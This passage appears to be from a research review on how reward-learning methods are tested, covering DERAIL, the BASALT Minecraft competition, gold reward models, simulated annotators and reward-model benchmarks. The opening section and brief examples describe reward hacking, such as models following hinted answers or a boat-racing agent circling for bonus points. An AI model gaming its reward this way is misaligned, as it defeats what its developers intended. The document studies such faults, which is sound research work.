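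The hinted multiple-choice questions in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) are simpler still. On questions with a hint, the proxy reward goes to the hinted answer, while the true reward always goes to the correct one. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants detectable loopholes in existing environments, including a suite of text games, so that a program can detect with certainty whether a model used one. But a program that checks for planted loopholes will miss any others, and *Countdown-Code* treats artificial loopholes as a weakness for studying how hacking emerges. An exact true reward reveals any hacking that lowers it, whether or not the loophole was planted.

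Countdown-Code and the hinted questions use fixed rules as proxies, so they test whether a model exploits a flawed reward but not whether a learning method produces one. To test reward learning, researchers would have to replace those rules with a reward model trained on labels and keep the true reward for scoring.

A testbed also needs a second version with the same true reward but a different layout or starting point. Researchers should report how often the labelled clips showed whatever determines the result in the second version. If the clips never showed it, a failure there is stronger evidence about the choice of clips than about learning from them. EPIC also requires a true reward that can be computed for steps nobody has taken. A formula based on positions and speeds makes this easy, but an Atari game gives a score only for moves that an agent plays.

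Finally, retraining has to take little enough compute that it can be repeated. The HalfCheetah study trained fifty new agents per setting. Doing the same in an Atari game would take 2.5 billion steps per setting, at the 50 million steps per agent that Ibarz and colleagues used. In a small grid, a program can compute the best policy for each learned reward directly.

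## Are small diagnostic tasks or open-ended tasks with human judges the better test?

Researchers have built both small diagnostic tasks, which have a simple known reward and usually involve no people, and open-ended tasks, which have human judges and no known reward. Retraining in a small grid takes little compute, but a method that works there may still be useless for a robot that should scramble an egg.

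Small diagnostic tasks are better for comparing reward-learning methods, because a bad score has few possible causes. Open-ended tasks with human judges are better for finding out whether an agent does what people want, but an agent can do well on these tasks without having learned a reward.

### One fault at a time

DERAIL, the suite by Freire and colleagues that includes the EarlyTerm tasks, is the best example of the small kind. They compare its tasks to unit tests, the short programs that software engineers use to check one part of a larger program. Their design follows three principles:

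- isolation: each task tests one ability or one common fault, so a failure points to its cause
- parsimony: each task is as simple as possible, so many algorithms can run on it and researchers can afford many repeats
- coverage: the tasks together test a wide range of abilities and faults, because an algorithm that passes one narrow test may fail another

RiskyPath tests whether an algorithm handles chance correctly. The agent can reach a goal by a safe route in two steps, or take a shortcut that leads straight to the goal half the time and into a trap the other half. The goal is worth 1 point and the trap −100, so the shortcut averages 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−100) = −49.5 points, compared with 1 for the safe route.

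The agent then stays where it is and collects the same reward at every remaining step. If an episode covers five steps including the start, the safe route earns 3 points. A lucky shortcut earns 4, because the agent arrives one step sooner, and an unlucky one loses 400.

Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an older method that infers a reward from an expert's behaviour, assumes that the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its return. By this formula, the expert should take the shortcut and get lucky exp(4 − 3), or about 2.7, times as often as they take the safe route. This treats the shortcut's outcome as the expert's choice, when it depends on chance. The method did badly on RiskyPath, while a later version that accounts for chance did well.

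NoisyObs tests whether an algorithm can ignore irrelevant information. The agent has to walk from a corner of a 5-by-5 grid to the centre and stay there. It receives its two coordinates and 20 random numbers. Behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions, did almost perfectly. One of the three GAIL implementations did much worse than the other two, although all three are supposed to implement the same algorithm.

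InitShift tests a learner that starts somewhere the expert never went. The agent goes left or right twice and ends at one of four points, worth +1, −1, −1 and +2 from left to right. The expert goes right both times and gets +2. The learner starts after a left turn, so it gets +1 if it goes left and −1 if it goes right, and the expert's recordings don't show which is better.

Algorithms that rate actions as well as positions had learned from the expert that going right is good, and they did worse than choosing at random, which gets 0 on average. Preference learning solved the task easily because the annotator compares the learner's own attempts. But on Branching, where the agent has to find one rewarding sequence of ten choices, preference learning did worse than methods that learn from demonstrations. A researcher who used only one of these tasks would be misled about which kind of feedback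 is better.

The four remaining tasks test more general abilities:

| Task | What the agent has to do | Notable result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parabola | follow a randomly drawn curve | one AIRL implementation almost matched the expert, another did worse than random |
| LargestSum | say which half of a list of 50 numbers has the larger sum | behavioural cloning matched the expert, most other methods didn't |
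| ProcGoal | reach a nearby goal in a grid too large to explore fully | behavioural cloning matched the expert, most other methods did reasonably well |
| Sort | sort four random numbers by swapping them | behavioural cloning earned nothing, one version of preference learning beat most other methods |

None of these rewards is meant to resemble human taste. Few annotators could tell which of two LargestSum clips was better without adding up a lot of numbers. A program supplied all the preference labels, so DERAIL can't reveal problems that come from annotators.

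### Tracing unstable results to their cause

Freire and colleagues also used the suite to investigate why results from Christiano and colleagues' preference method varied so much between runs. They found a clue in NoisyObs, where they used a 7-by-7 grid and varied the number of random inputs from 5 to 500, with 24 runs at each setting. More noise should make the task harder, yet the average return was higher with 50 random inputs than with 5. Results varied widely between runs with 5 inputs and were more consistent with 500, though even the best runs with 500 were poor.

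Their explanation is that noise helps by making the agent behave less predictably. The annotator compares clips of the agent's behaviour, so if the agent settles into a habit too early, the clips look alike and the labels contain little new information.

They tested this by trying the three remedies from the Branching experiments on the whole suite. Making 10% of the agent's actions random while collecting clips gave the most stable results, with returns similar to or much higher than the original method's on every task. The random actions and the bonus for rarely compared situations both helped considerably on LargestSum, probably because the labels became more balanced.

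This is good diagnostic work but not quite proof, because Freire and colleagues measured the agents' returns, not how varied the clips were. They tried the remedies only on DERAIL's own tasks, so it is unclear whether the improvement carries over to larger ones. For example, random actions might make a walking robot fall, though they do little harm in a grid.

### Tasks that nobody can write a reward for

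Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) took the opposite approach in *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal* with BASALT, the Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks. It ran as a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022. Teams built agents for four tasks in the video game Minecraft. Each task came with a short English description and recordings of people doing it, but no reward function.

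| Task | Description, shortened | Time limit | Average time for people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FindCave | find a cave without digging down from the surface, and stop inside it | 3 minutes | 1 minute |
| MakeWaterfall | build a beautiful waterfall, then stop where there is a scenic view of it | 5 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | next to a village house, build a pen with a gate and at least two animals of one kind, without harming the village | 5 minutes | 2 minutes |
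| BuildVillageHouse | build a house in the style of the village without harming the village, then show it from all sides | 12 minutes | 6.5 minutes |

Shah and colleagues chose Minecraft because it allows many possible goals, so an agent couldn't infer the right one from the environment. An agent in a village could explore, dig, fight or farm, and nothing there indicates that it should build a pen.

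They also wanted tasks whose reward is too hard to write down, because learning from feedback is most useful there. A program can easily check whether an agent has poured out a bucket of water, but not so easily whether the resulting waterfall is beautiful. If a reward formula is only roughly right, an agent may also exploit it. In their example, an agent in a boat-racing game kept circling to collect bonus points and never finished the race.

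Human judging also avoids a problem Ibarz and colleagues had in Atari, where annotators sometimes preferred different behaviour from what the game's score rewarded. In BASALT, the judges read the same description as the teams, so no separate formula can conflict with their assessments. Individual judges and annotators can still disagree about what makes a waterfall beautiful.

### Scoring by matches

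A judge watches videos of two agents attempting the same task in the same Minecraft world, and decides which did better or calls it a draw. TrueSkill, a rating system for games, turns these results into scores. It stores an estimate of each agent's skill and a standard deviation for the uncertainty in that estimate. Beating a highly rated opponent raises the estimate more than beating a weak one. New agents' ratings are very uncertain, so they change quickly at first and less with each further match. The organisers' software chose the matches that should reduce the uncertainty most.

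To combine the ratings from the four tasks, the organisers subtracted the task's average from each rating and divided the result by the standard deviation of all the agents' ratings on that task, or by 1 if the standard deviation was less than 1. Suppose every agent fails at building a house and their ratings have a standard deviation of only 0.05. An agent 0.1 points above average would score 2 for a trivial difference if the organisers divided by 0.05, so the minimum divisor of 1 keeps its score at 0.1.

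These scores depend on who else took part, so researchers can't compare them between years. A score of 0.7 means that an agent beat much of that year's competition, not that it completed 70% of the task.

### What won

Hand-written rules did very well in both years. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that a team called KAIROS won in 2021. KAIROS used about 82,000 labelled images to train one network to recognise caves, animals, water and other features, and trained another network to walk around by imitating people. Hand-written rules determined what the agent did and when. In FindCave, for example, the program ended the episode once the first network indicated with high confidence that the agent was in a cave.

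KAIROS won with an average score of 0.67, ahead of teams with 0.61 and 0.55. Its win came entirely from MakeWaterfall, where it scored 2.81; its other scores were between −0.23 and 0.15. Shah and colleagues say that a second evaluation might have ranked the top three differently, and a rough calculation supports them. They give a typical standard deviation of 0.7 for one agent's rating on one task, so an average over four independent tasks would have a standard deviation of at most 0.35, compared with a gap of 0.12 between first and third place.

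The third-place team, NotYourRL, tried the preference method of Ibarz and colleagues. For lack of time, it generated the labels by rule, ranking clips of people above clips of the agent, clips of the agent above clips of random behaviour, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted over 80% of the labels correctly on every task, but it could do that by telling experts from beginners, without learning what makes a good waterfall. Training on the reward model didn't visibly improve the agent, so the team submitted one trained only by imitation.

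In 2022, teams could start from VPT, a model that OpenAI had trained on videos of people playing Minecraft, so their agents could already move around. The scores below come from *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023).

| Player | Approach | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two people | | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp (winner) | written rules with learned image recognition and movement | 0.73 |
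| UniTeam | copying people's actions from the most similar recorded situation | 0.13 |
| Organisers' baseline | behavioural cloning | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | imitation combined with human preferences | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | imitation, with the aim of adding human preferences | −0.38 |
| Random agent | | −1.35 |

GoUp built its houses with fixed sequences of actions for pillars, walls and doors. KAIROS, which had won with written rules the year before, switched to learning from preferences and finished slightly behind the baseline. Judges awarded a separate prize for research ideas to UniTeam, KAIROS and KABasalt, but not to GoUp.

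The competition's results are weak evidence against preference learning because the organisers limited each team to four days of training on one graphics processor and ten hours of human feedback for all four tasks. At the rate Ibarz and colleagues assumed, 2.5 hours per task is enough for about 1,900 labels, compared with the 6,800 they used for a single Atari game. The results do show that a team could win a competition designed for learning from human feedback by putting much of the goal into code.

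### The dispute over hand-written rules

The organisers allowed almost any method. Their main restriction was that teams couldn't extract information from inside the Minecraft software, because a robot has no such access to the real world. A critic in an online discussion of the announcement thought this was too lax, because the tasks seemed simple enough to solve with rules and a lot of work, and such solutions wouldn't extend to harder tasks. The critic would have preferred a test in which designers don't know the task in advance and the agent has to learn it from demonstrations or a description.

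One of the organisers replied that people who build practical AI systems do know the task in advance. If reward functions really are hard to write, it should be possible to find tasks where people fail even when they are allowed to write one. The organisers had dropped a couple of candidate tasks because hand-written rules might have solved them. This organiser was less sure about heuristics, meaning written rules for how to act, but predicted that they wouldn't be enough either unless someone put in more work than learning from demonstrations would take.

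The critic was right about which methods would win. But GoUp scored far below both people, and neither winner relied on rules alone, since both had to learn to recognise things in images. The organiser's reply defends BASALT well as a test of whether anyone can build an agent for a vague task, but a high score may come from a clever script, so BASALT isn't a good test of reward learning.

Banning hand-written rules would cause its own problems. MineRL Diamond, a related competition with a fixed reward, restricted teams' methods, and Milani and colleagues note that organisers of such competitions have to keep explaining and enforcing the restrictions. Researchers could instead keep the final tasks secret until the code is finished, as the critic's suggestion implies. When comparing two reward-learning methods, they can also give both the same scripts, starting model and recordings, so that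 only the learned reward differs.

### What the small tasks leave out

BASALT revealed difficulties that DERAIL's tasks don't contain. Behavioural cloning matched the expert on three of DERAIL's tasks, but in Minecraft it did much worse than people. The 2021 baseline learned to walk up to waterfalls but usually didn't make any. Shah and colleagues think this is because pouring water makes up a tiny fraction of the actions in the recordings, although the whole task depends on it.

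Memory also mattered. The second-place team in 2021 used a network that remembers earlier steps, which helped its agent stay near its waterfall and end the episode there instead of wandering off. DERAIL's tasks don't require memory, because the agent always receives everything it needs to choose its next action. Researchers could add small tasks for memory and for rare but decisive actions, but they needed a larger task to discover that these were missing.

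### What human judgement costs and adds

*BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) published the 2022 competition's data as a benchmark. It contains 13,928 videos of people doing the tasks and 3,049 comparisons between 17 players: 13 teams' agents, the baseline, the random agent and two people. Researchers can compare a new agent with these players without paying to have all of them judged again.

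The BASALT judging took 65 people 273 hours and cost $14,849, or about $4.87 per comparison between two players. Each player took part in about 359 comparisons. Giving a new agent the same number would cost about $1,750 and take 32 hours of judging. The 2021 proposal estimated about $100 per submission. Testing twenty versions of a method would cost about $35,000 on BASALT, while DERAIL requires no paid judges.

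Slow judging also holds back development. In 2021, the public leaderboard had so few comparisons that its ranking was completely different from the final one, so teams couldn't reliably tell whether a change had helped. They made 271 submissions, compared with 1,190 for MineRL Diamond, although Shah and colleagues also blame the low number on a clumsy submission system.

Judgements can vary with the people who make them. The share of comparisons that were draws fell from 80% in 2021 to between 28% and 44% in 2022, depending on the task. The agents had improved, but the organisers had also replaced a small group of contractors with crowd workers, so they can't tell how much each change contributed to the drop. Although the crowd workers had to pass a Minecraft quiz and explain each decision in writing, the organisers discarded 417 answers, about 12% of the total, as low quality.

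This money buys information that a simple success rate would leave out, because judges also answered specific questions about each pair of videos. GoUp's agent created waterfalls almost as reliably as people did, but it was worse at choosing a location and taking a good picture. The random agent did poorly on almost every question except which player harmed the village least, because it got nothing done and so did little damage.

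Milani and colleagues recommend human judges for the final evaluation but want automatic methods for quick feedback during development. They also include a fifth task, making a diamond shovel, which has an ordinary reward function. Using both kinds of evaluation is sensible, as long as researchers don't assume that a method that can find diamonds can also judge how good a waterfall is.

### Getting the difficulty right

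A test can't separate good methods from bad ones if all of them succeed or all of them fail. A project on extracting human preferences from trained agents had this problem. It built on *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (2020), which proposes that an agent trained around people will learn to represent their preferences in its network. If so, a second program should need only a few labels to learn those preferences from the agent's network.

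The follow-up project tested this in two environments. In a small grid, an agent collected apples, and a simulated person switched on an electric fence if the agent took too many. A program had to predict whether the person was satisfied. In a version of the shooting game Doom, a monster replaced the person, and the program had to predict whom the monster was attacking. The researchers compared a program built on the trained agent's network with a new network that saw only the environment, both with 50 labelled examples.

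The measure of accuracy was AUC, the probability that a program gives a higher score to a random positive example than to a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

| Environment | Built on the agent's network | New network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apples and fence | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Doom | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The agent's network gave little or no advantage over a new network, so the researchers stopped. But in the apple grid, the new network was so accurate that it left little room for improvement. One of the researchers later agreed that this preference was probably too easy to predict from the environment, and that other preferences would be too hard for either network. A useful test would need a preference that the agent has learned but that a new network can't learn from 50 examples. The team had chosen its preferences mostly by intuition. The result is therefore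 only weak evidence against the idea.

BASALT had the opposite problem in 2021, when some of its tasks were too hard. No team made much progress on BuildVillageHouse, and all of them scored between −0.06 and 0.18, so the task hardly affected the ranking. Even FindCave, which the organisers had intended to be easy, slowed teams down.

Researchers can check a task's difficulty before a full experiment by confirming that there is a clear gap between a simple baseline and an upper limit, such as an expert or an agent trained on the true reward. With human judges, the share of draws also helps them judge difficulty. At 80% draws, 1,000 comparisons produce only 200 winners, whereas the 2022 average of 37% gives 630. Small tasks have an advantage because researchers can adjust the difficulty directly, for example by adding random inputs to NoisyObs or choices to Branching, and find the point at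 which each method fails.

### What researchers use now

BASALT's tasks are still in use, but not always with human judges. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) uses the Minecraft worlds from the 2022 competition and compares its agent with methods such as GoUp's. For fairness, it replaces the judges with fixed criteria. An agent succeeds at FindCave by entering a cave or ravine, and at MakeWaterfall by pouring out the water and ending the episode with the waterfall in view.

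These criteria take little effort to apply and give the same result every time. But they don't measure whether the waterfall is beautiful, which was much of the reason for having judges. In 2022, GoUp's agent created waterfalls almost as often as people did, but the judges still rated people far higher overall.

Other recent Minecraft benchmarks also score agents by what a program can check:

- *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) measures progress by the items an agent obtains on the way from a log to a diamond.
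- *MineNPC-Task* (2026) uses tasks derived from experts, with simple programs that decide whether the agent has passed.
- *MineEvolve* (2026) reports success rates on 70 tasks from MCU, a large collection of Minecraft tasks, with models such as GPT-5.5 controlling the agent.
- *MineExplorer* (2026) starts from the same collection. It keeps 1,497 of 3,382 basic tasks, leaving out those that depend heavily on knowledge of Minecraft, and combines them into longer tasks of graded difficulty. People check the resulting tasks, and the ones they reject are left out.

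These benchmarks mainly test whether an agent can carry out a task, not whether it can learn from feedback what the task is. Researchers who use them for reward learning have to hide the success criteria and check those criteria against people's judgements, as with any other known reward.

A model could also do some of the judging. *MineStudio* (2024), a software toolkit for building Minecraft agents, uses vision-language models to evaluate videos of completed tasks. Researchers could test such a judge on BEDD's 3,049 human comparisons before using it to evaluate new agents, especially on pairs in which both agents made a waterfall and people still preferred one.

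Newer work on language models also uses small diagnostic tasks, such as the number puzzles in Countdown-Code, which isolate one fault and need no human judges.

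## What serves as ground truth when the behaviour is text?

Developers can train a chatbot from comparisons, much as researchers train a simulated robot. The comparisons are between whole answers instead of clips, and the reward model usually rates each answer once, when it is complete. But nobody has a formula for a good answer, so there is no hidden reward, such as a game score, for evaluating the trained chatbot.

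Asking people every time is slow and expensive, so researchers use a substitute for the hidden reward. This can be a large reward model, a language model that compares answers on request, or a program that checks whether an answer is correct.

### A reward model treated as the truth

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, took a reward model with 6 billion parameters that OpenAI had trained on human comparisons, and treated its ratings as the truth. They called it the gold reward model. Their experiments had four steps:

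1. A language model writes pairs of answers to the same prompts.
2. The gold model rates both answers, and the software labels the higher-rated one as better.
3. A smaller reward model, the proxy, learns from these labels.
4. The researchers optimise the answers for a high proxy rating, and the gold model rates the result.

They produced 100,000 labels this way and tested proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Human labels would have cost too much because fitting a curve takes many measurements and the differences between them are small.

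They optimised the answers in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy rating. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that its answers get higher proxy ratings.

Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence to measure how far the answers had moved from the original model's. It is the logarithm of how many times more likely the optimised model is than the original to give an answer, averaged over the optimised model's answers. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0 for one answer and 5.9 for 1,000.

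As optimisation proceeds, the gold rating rises at first and then falls, while the proxy rating keeps rising. Gao and colleagues call this over-optimisation. If d is the square root of the KL divergence and the gold rating starts at 0, these formulas fit the gold rating well:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The constant α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. Under the first formula, the gold rating peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is 1.25 at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. Choosing from more than that lowers the gold rating of the chosen answer. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before the gold rating fell.

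The researchers chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it also fit when they checked it with up to 60,000.

The ranking of two reward-learning methods can depend on how hard the answers are optimised. Suppose method A produces a proxy with α = 1 and β = 0.2, and method B produces one with α = 0.8 and β = 0.1. A is ahead by 0.8 to 0.7 at d = 1, but B is ahead by 1.5 to 1.2 at d = 3. Researchers should therefore report the whole curve, or at least its peak.

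### What a gold model gets wrong

A gold model approximates human preferences because it was trained on people's comparisons, but it also has errors from that training. If it overrates long answers, a proxy that learns to overrate them too isn't marked down for it. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their set-up is that it captures the gap between the proxy and the labels, but not between the labels and what people want.

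Shared errors are especially likely when the gold model and the proxy are related, and here both were GPT-3 models. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that reward models score text from their own base model, or its close relatives, somewhat higher than other reward models do. A gold model related to the proxy could share this bias and so fail to reveal it.

Some gold models don't agree closely with the labels they learned from. The one that *W2S-AlignTree* (2025) used for summaries had a validation accuracy of 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of the other 28% may come from disagreement among the labellers, which no model could predict. Still, once the gold model has relabelled the data, its mistakes count as correct answers.

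Researchers still use this set-up, with larger models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama as the gold model. Their proxies came from a different family, Qwen3, which reduces the risk of shared errors. They wanted to know how much M comparisons can improve a chatbot. In their simplified theory, the true ratings of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the gain in true rating is at most

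σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence and p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. The square root and logarithm appear because the task amounts to picking the best of many random draws. The highest of N draws from a bell curve is only about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average, and M comparisons cover at most 2M answers. If K is already larger than the logarithm in the formula, further optimisation can't raise this limit.

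The experimental results fitted the theory well. With M between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold rating for the smallest proxy. If that pattern continued, raising the rating again by as much as it rose between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. But ln M explained 99.0% of the variation and would give an estimate of 150 million, so such extrapolations are very uncertain. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

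The link between the ground truth and human preferences can be weaker still. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trains its gold model on preferences inferred from Reddit votes on stories rather than from side-by-side comparisons. The paper states that the gold model's target is not a human judgement made on request.

### Language models as annotators

Researchers can ask an existing language model which of two answers is better, instead of training a gold model. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simulator in which such models label the training data and judge the finished chatbots. It has 13 simulated annotators, created by varying the underlying model, the wording of the prompt and the examples in it. For the training labels, the simulator also reverses 25% of the choices at random. B-Pref's Mistake annotator does the same, but less often.

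Without the reversals, the simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three crowd workers 65% of the time, about as often as another crowd worker did (66%). They cost $12 per 1,000 comparisons, compared with $300 for crowd workers. However, the researchers had kept only the 16 out of 34 candidate crowd workers who agreed with the researchers' own choices on more than 70% of test questions.

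It matters more whether training methods rank in the same order with simulated annotators as with human ones. Dubois and colleagues trained and judged chatbots with simulated annotators, then did the same with people. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each chatbot won against Davinci003, an OpenAI model.

| Training method | Simulated annotators | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 46.8 | 55.1 |
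| Best of 1,024 answers | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Expert iteration (imitating best-of-n answers) | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| Imitating 52,000 example answers | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| Imitating 10,000 example answers | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Binary FeedME (imitating preferred answers) | 36.6 | 37.9 |

The paper's main result is a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. This includes four models that the researchers didn't train, among them GPT-4 and the untuned LLaMA 7B, which are so far apart that almost any judge would order them correctly. Without those four, the correlation is 0.94, which means that one neighbouring pair among the six remaining chatbots swapped places.

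The swapped pair are the two chatbots that only imitated examples. The four methods that learned from preferences came out in the same order, which is encouraging, though four is a small number. Two other methods were never tried with human feedback because they did so poorly in simulation. The experiment shows that methods which do well in the simulator also do well with people, but it can't show whether some methods that do poorly in the simulator would have done well with people.

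### Do the annotators need to disagree?

Chatbots optimised using human labels improved at first, then got worse as optimisation continued. This over-optimisation also appeared with AlpacaFarm's noisy pool of simulated annotators. It did not appear with a single GPT-4 prompt, even though one such prompt agreed with people 68% of the time, more often than the pool did. GPT-4's labels also made best-of-1,024 look much better than PPO, whereas PPO did better with human labels.

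Dubois and colleagues' explanation is that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which is easier to exploit. They measured how often a single label differed from the majority of three others by the same kind of annotator:

| Annotator | Average error |
| --- | --- |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 |
| Pool of 13, no reversals | 0.26 |
| People | 0.35 |
| Pool of 13, 25% reversed | 0.43 |

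The inconsistency doesn't have to come from different annotators. Over-optimisation was strongest with both the 13 annotators and the random reversals, but it also seemed to appear with the reversals alone.

Over-optimisation does not always require noisy labels. Gao and colleagues' gold model labelled every pair without random errors, and their proxies still led to over-optimisation. A proxy can also be inaccurate because it is small or has too few labels. A simulator has to produce a reward model about as inaccurate as the one that human labels would give, and in AlpacaFarm this required noisy labels.

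The realistic simulator produced poor training labels. When people judged the chatbots, the one trained with PPO on the noisy pool's labels won 43% of comparisons, no better than the 44% of the chatbot it started from. PPO won 50% with labels from the single GPT-4 prompt and 55% with human labels. Comparing methods requires an annotator that errs as much as people do, but the most accurate annotator available is the better choice for training a good chatbot.

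Like the crowd workers, the simulated annotators were also biased towards longer answers. Choosing the best of 16 answers raised the average length from 278 to 570 characters. Sharing this bias makes the simulator more faithful to human judgement, but it doesn't make the longer answers better.

### How well do newer models agree with people?

Researchers now routinely use language models as judges. The models' reported agreement with people depends heavily on what the judge has to decide.

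*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tests whether a response breaks a specific rule. Its judge agreed with human annotators 86.7% of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another 88.9% of the time. Overall preferences are harder to match. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the majority of three experts 75.3% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 73.9%.

Those last two figures look almost equal, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.44 for GPT-5-Thinking and 0.27 for Gemini. These values imply that chance alone would have produced about 56% agreement for GPT-5-Thinking and 64% for Gemini. Chance agreement is high when a judge and the experts both favour the same side most of the time. A judge that always picked the more popular side could often agree with the experts and still have a kappa of 0.

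Some comparisons with people are also less impressive than they seem. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a judge of written arguments matched the human majority 72.0% of the time, while two people agreed with each other only 56.0% of the time. But a majority is easier to match than an individual, because individual differences partly cancel out. If two people agree 56% of the time, a typical person picks the more popular argument at most about 67% of the time. The judge was therefore slightly better than a typical person at predicting the majority, but by less than the 16-point gap suggests.

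*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) summarises other known weaknesses. The order of two answers can affect a judge's choice, and judges favour their own text. A judge can also be very consistent without agreeing with people. In one study the paper cites, two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with a human panel's scores.

High agreement may not be enough either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people sometimes pick an answer without having a settled opinion, so a judge that predicts those picks hasn't learned anything they value. Researchers can test for this by rewording the question. If people's answers change with the wording, a judge's agreement with one version is weak evidence that it has learned what they value.

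### Answers that a program can check

For some prompts, a program can check the answer without relying on anyone's taste. It can compare a mathematics answer with the known solution, or run a piece of code on test cases. The reward is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it doesn't. Lambert explains in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on training language models, that the same check can produce preference labels. A correct solution ranks above an incorrect one, and an answer that obeys an instruction such as "respond in all lowercase" ranks above one that ignores it.

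These labels are the closest text comes to a game score, but they still contain errors. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik and colleagues had trouble checking answers to ordinary people's mathematics questions, because correct answers differed in rounding, units and length. They used a language model to compare answers with the reference, but it made mistakes, so they verified every example by hand. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used software that recognises equal expressions, so that 1¾ and 7/4 both count as correct. A model can also guess the right option in a multiple-choice question after nonsensical reasoning.

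The reward is also sparse. It scores a nearly correct proof the same as gibberish, so two wrong answers tie, just as two clips without a reward do. Frick and colleagues collected 32 answers per prompt and discarded prompts on which all 32 were right or all were wrong. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 72% chance of failing all 32 attempts, while one that solves it 10% of the time has a 3% chance. Whether a set of problems is informative therefore depends on the model that answers them, and problems that suit today's models will be too easy for later ones.

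Correctness can also differ from what people prefer. *SWE-IF* (2025) compared 31 language models on programming tasks and found that passing the tests and following instructions about the code together predicted human preference much better than either did alone. Many prompts have no correct answer. Lambert's example is a request for a poem about an optimistic goldfish, which two models answered in quite different styles.

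### Which benchmark predicts a good chatbot?

Researchers often evaluate a reward model without training a chatbot on it. They use fixed sets of answers, each with a known winner, and count how often the reward model scores the winner highest. The winner can be the answer people preferred or the one that is correct.

Frick and colleagues' benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has a human preference part and a correctness part. The first contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The second covers 2,555 prompts on general knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and instruction following.

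To find out which part is more useful, the researchers trained nine copies of the same chatbot with DPO, a method that trains a chatbot directly on preferences. A different reward model chose the training pairs for each copy. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes on the copies. A reward model's accuracy on the human-vote part was the best predictor of its copy's final score, with a correlation of 0.77. Accuracy on the correctness part predicted the score less well. When the researchers adjusted the final scores for the style of the answers, only the human-vote part became slightly less predictive.

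With only nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The comparison also favours the human part, because the benchmark's votes, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena.

*RewardBench 2* uses correctness as its ground truth. For most of its 1,865 prompts, a reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. A program can't check correctness for all of the prompts. For factual questions, for instance, two language models had to agree on which answers were accurate. One of the six categories contains questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", and a reward model should rate those answers about equally.

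Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers, mostly on tasks with checkable answers. The models' benchmark scores predicted the results very well, with a correlation of 0.87. The scores were much less predictive when the researchers used 17 reward models to train chatbots with PPO. Nine reward models with benchmark scores from about 50 to 69 all produced chatbots that scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Five others had benchmark scores from about 66 to 73 but produced worse chatbots, which scored between 54.5 and 58.5. These five had a different base model from the chatbot or had been trained on different prompts.

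The researchers made the remaining three reward models deliberately bad by training them on reversed labels. Malik and colleagues also ran PPE on all 17, so their published scores allow a direct comparison. The table gives correlations calculated from those scores for the other 14 models.

| Benchmark | Winners based on | Correlation with best-of-16 results | Correlation with PPO results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
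| *RewardBench 2* | correctness | 0.65 | −0.72 |
| PPE, correctness part | correctness | 0.85 | −0.72 |
| PPE, human part | preference | 0.88 | −0.29 |

Human preference predicted the best-of-16 results at least as well as correctness did, even though most of those tasks have checkable answers. None of the benchmarks predicted which reward model would be better for PPO. The negative correlations come mainly from the five mismatched reward models and probably wouldn't hold in general. Including the three deliberately bad reward models changes the correlation between *RewardBench 2* and PPO performance from −0.72 to 0.72. So a benchmark can be good enough to detect a terrible reward model but not to show which of two decent ones is better, and a single correlation may not reveal the difference.

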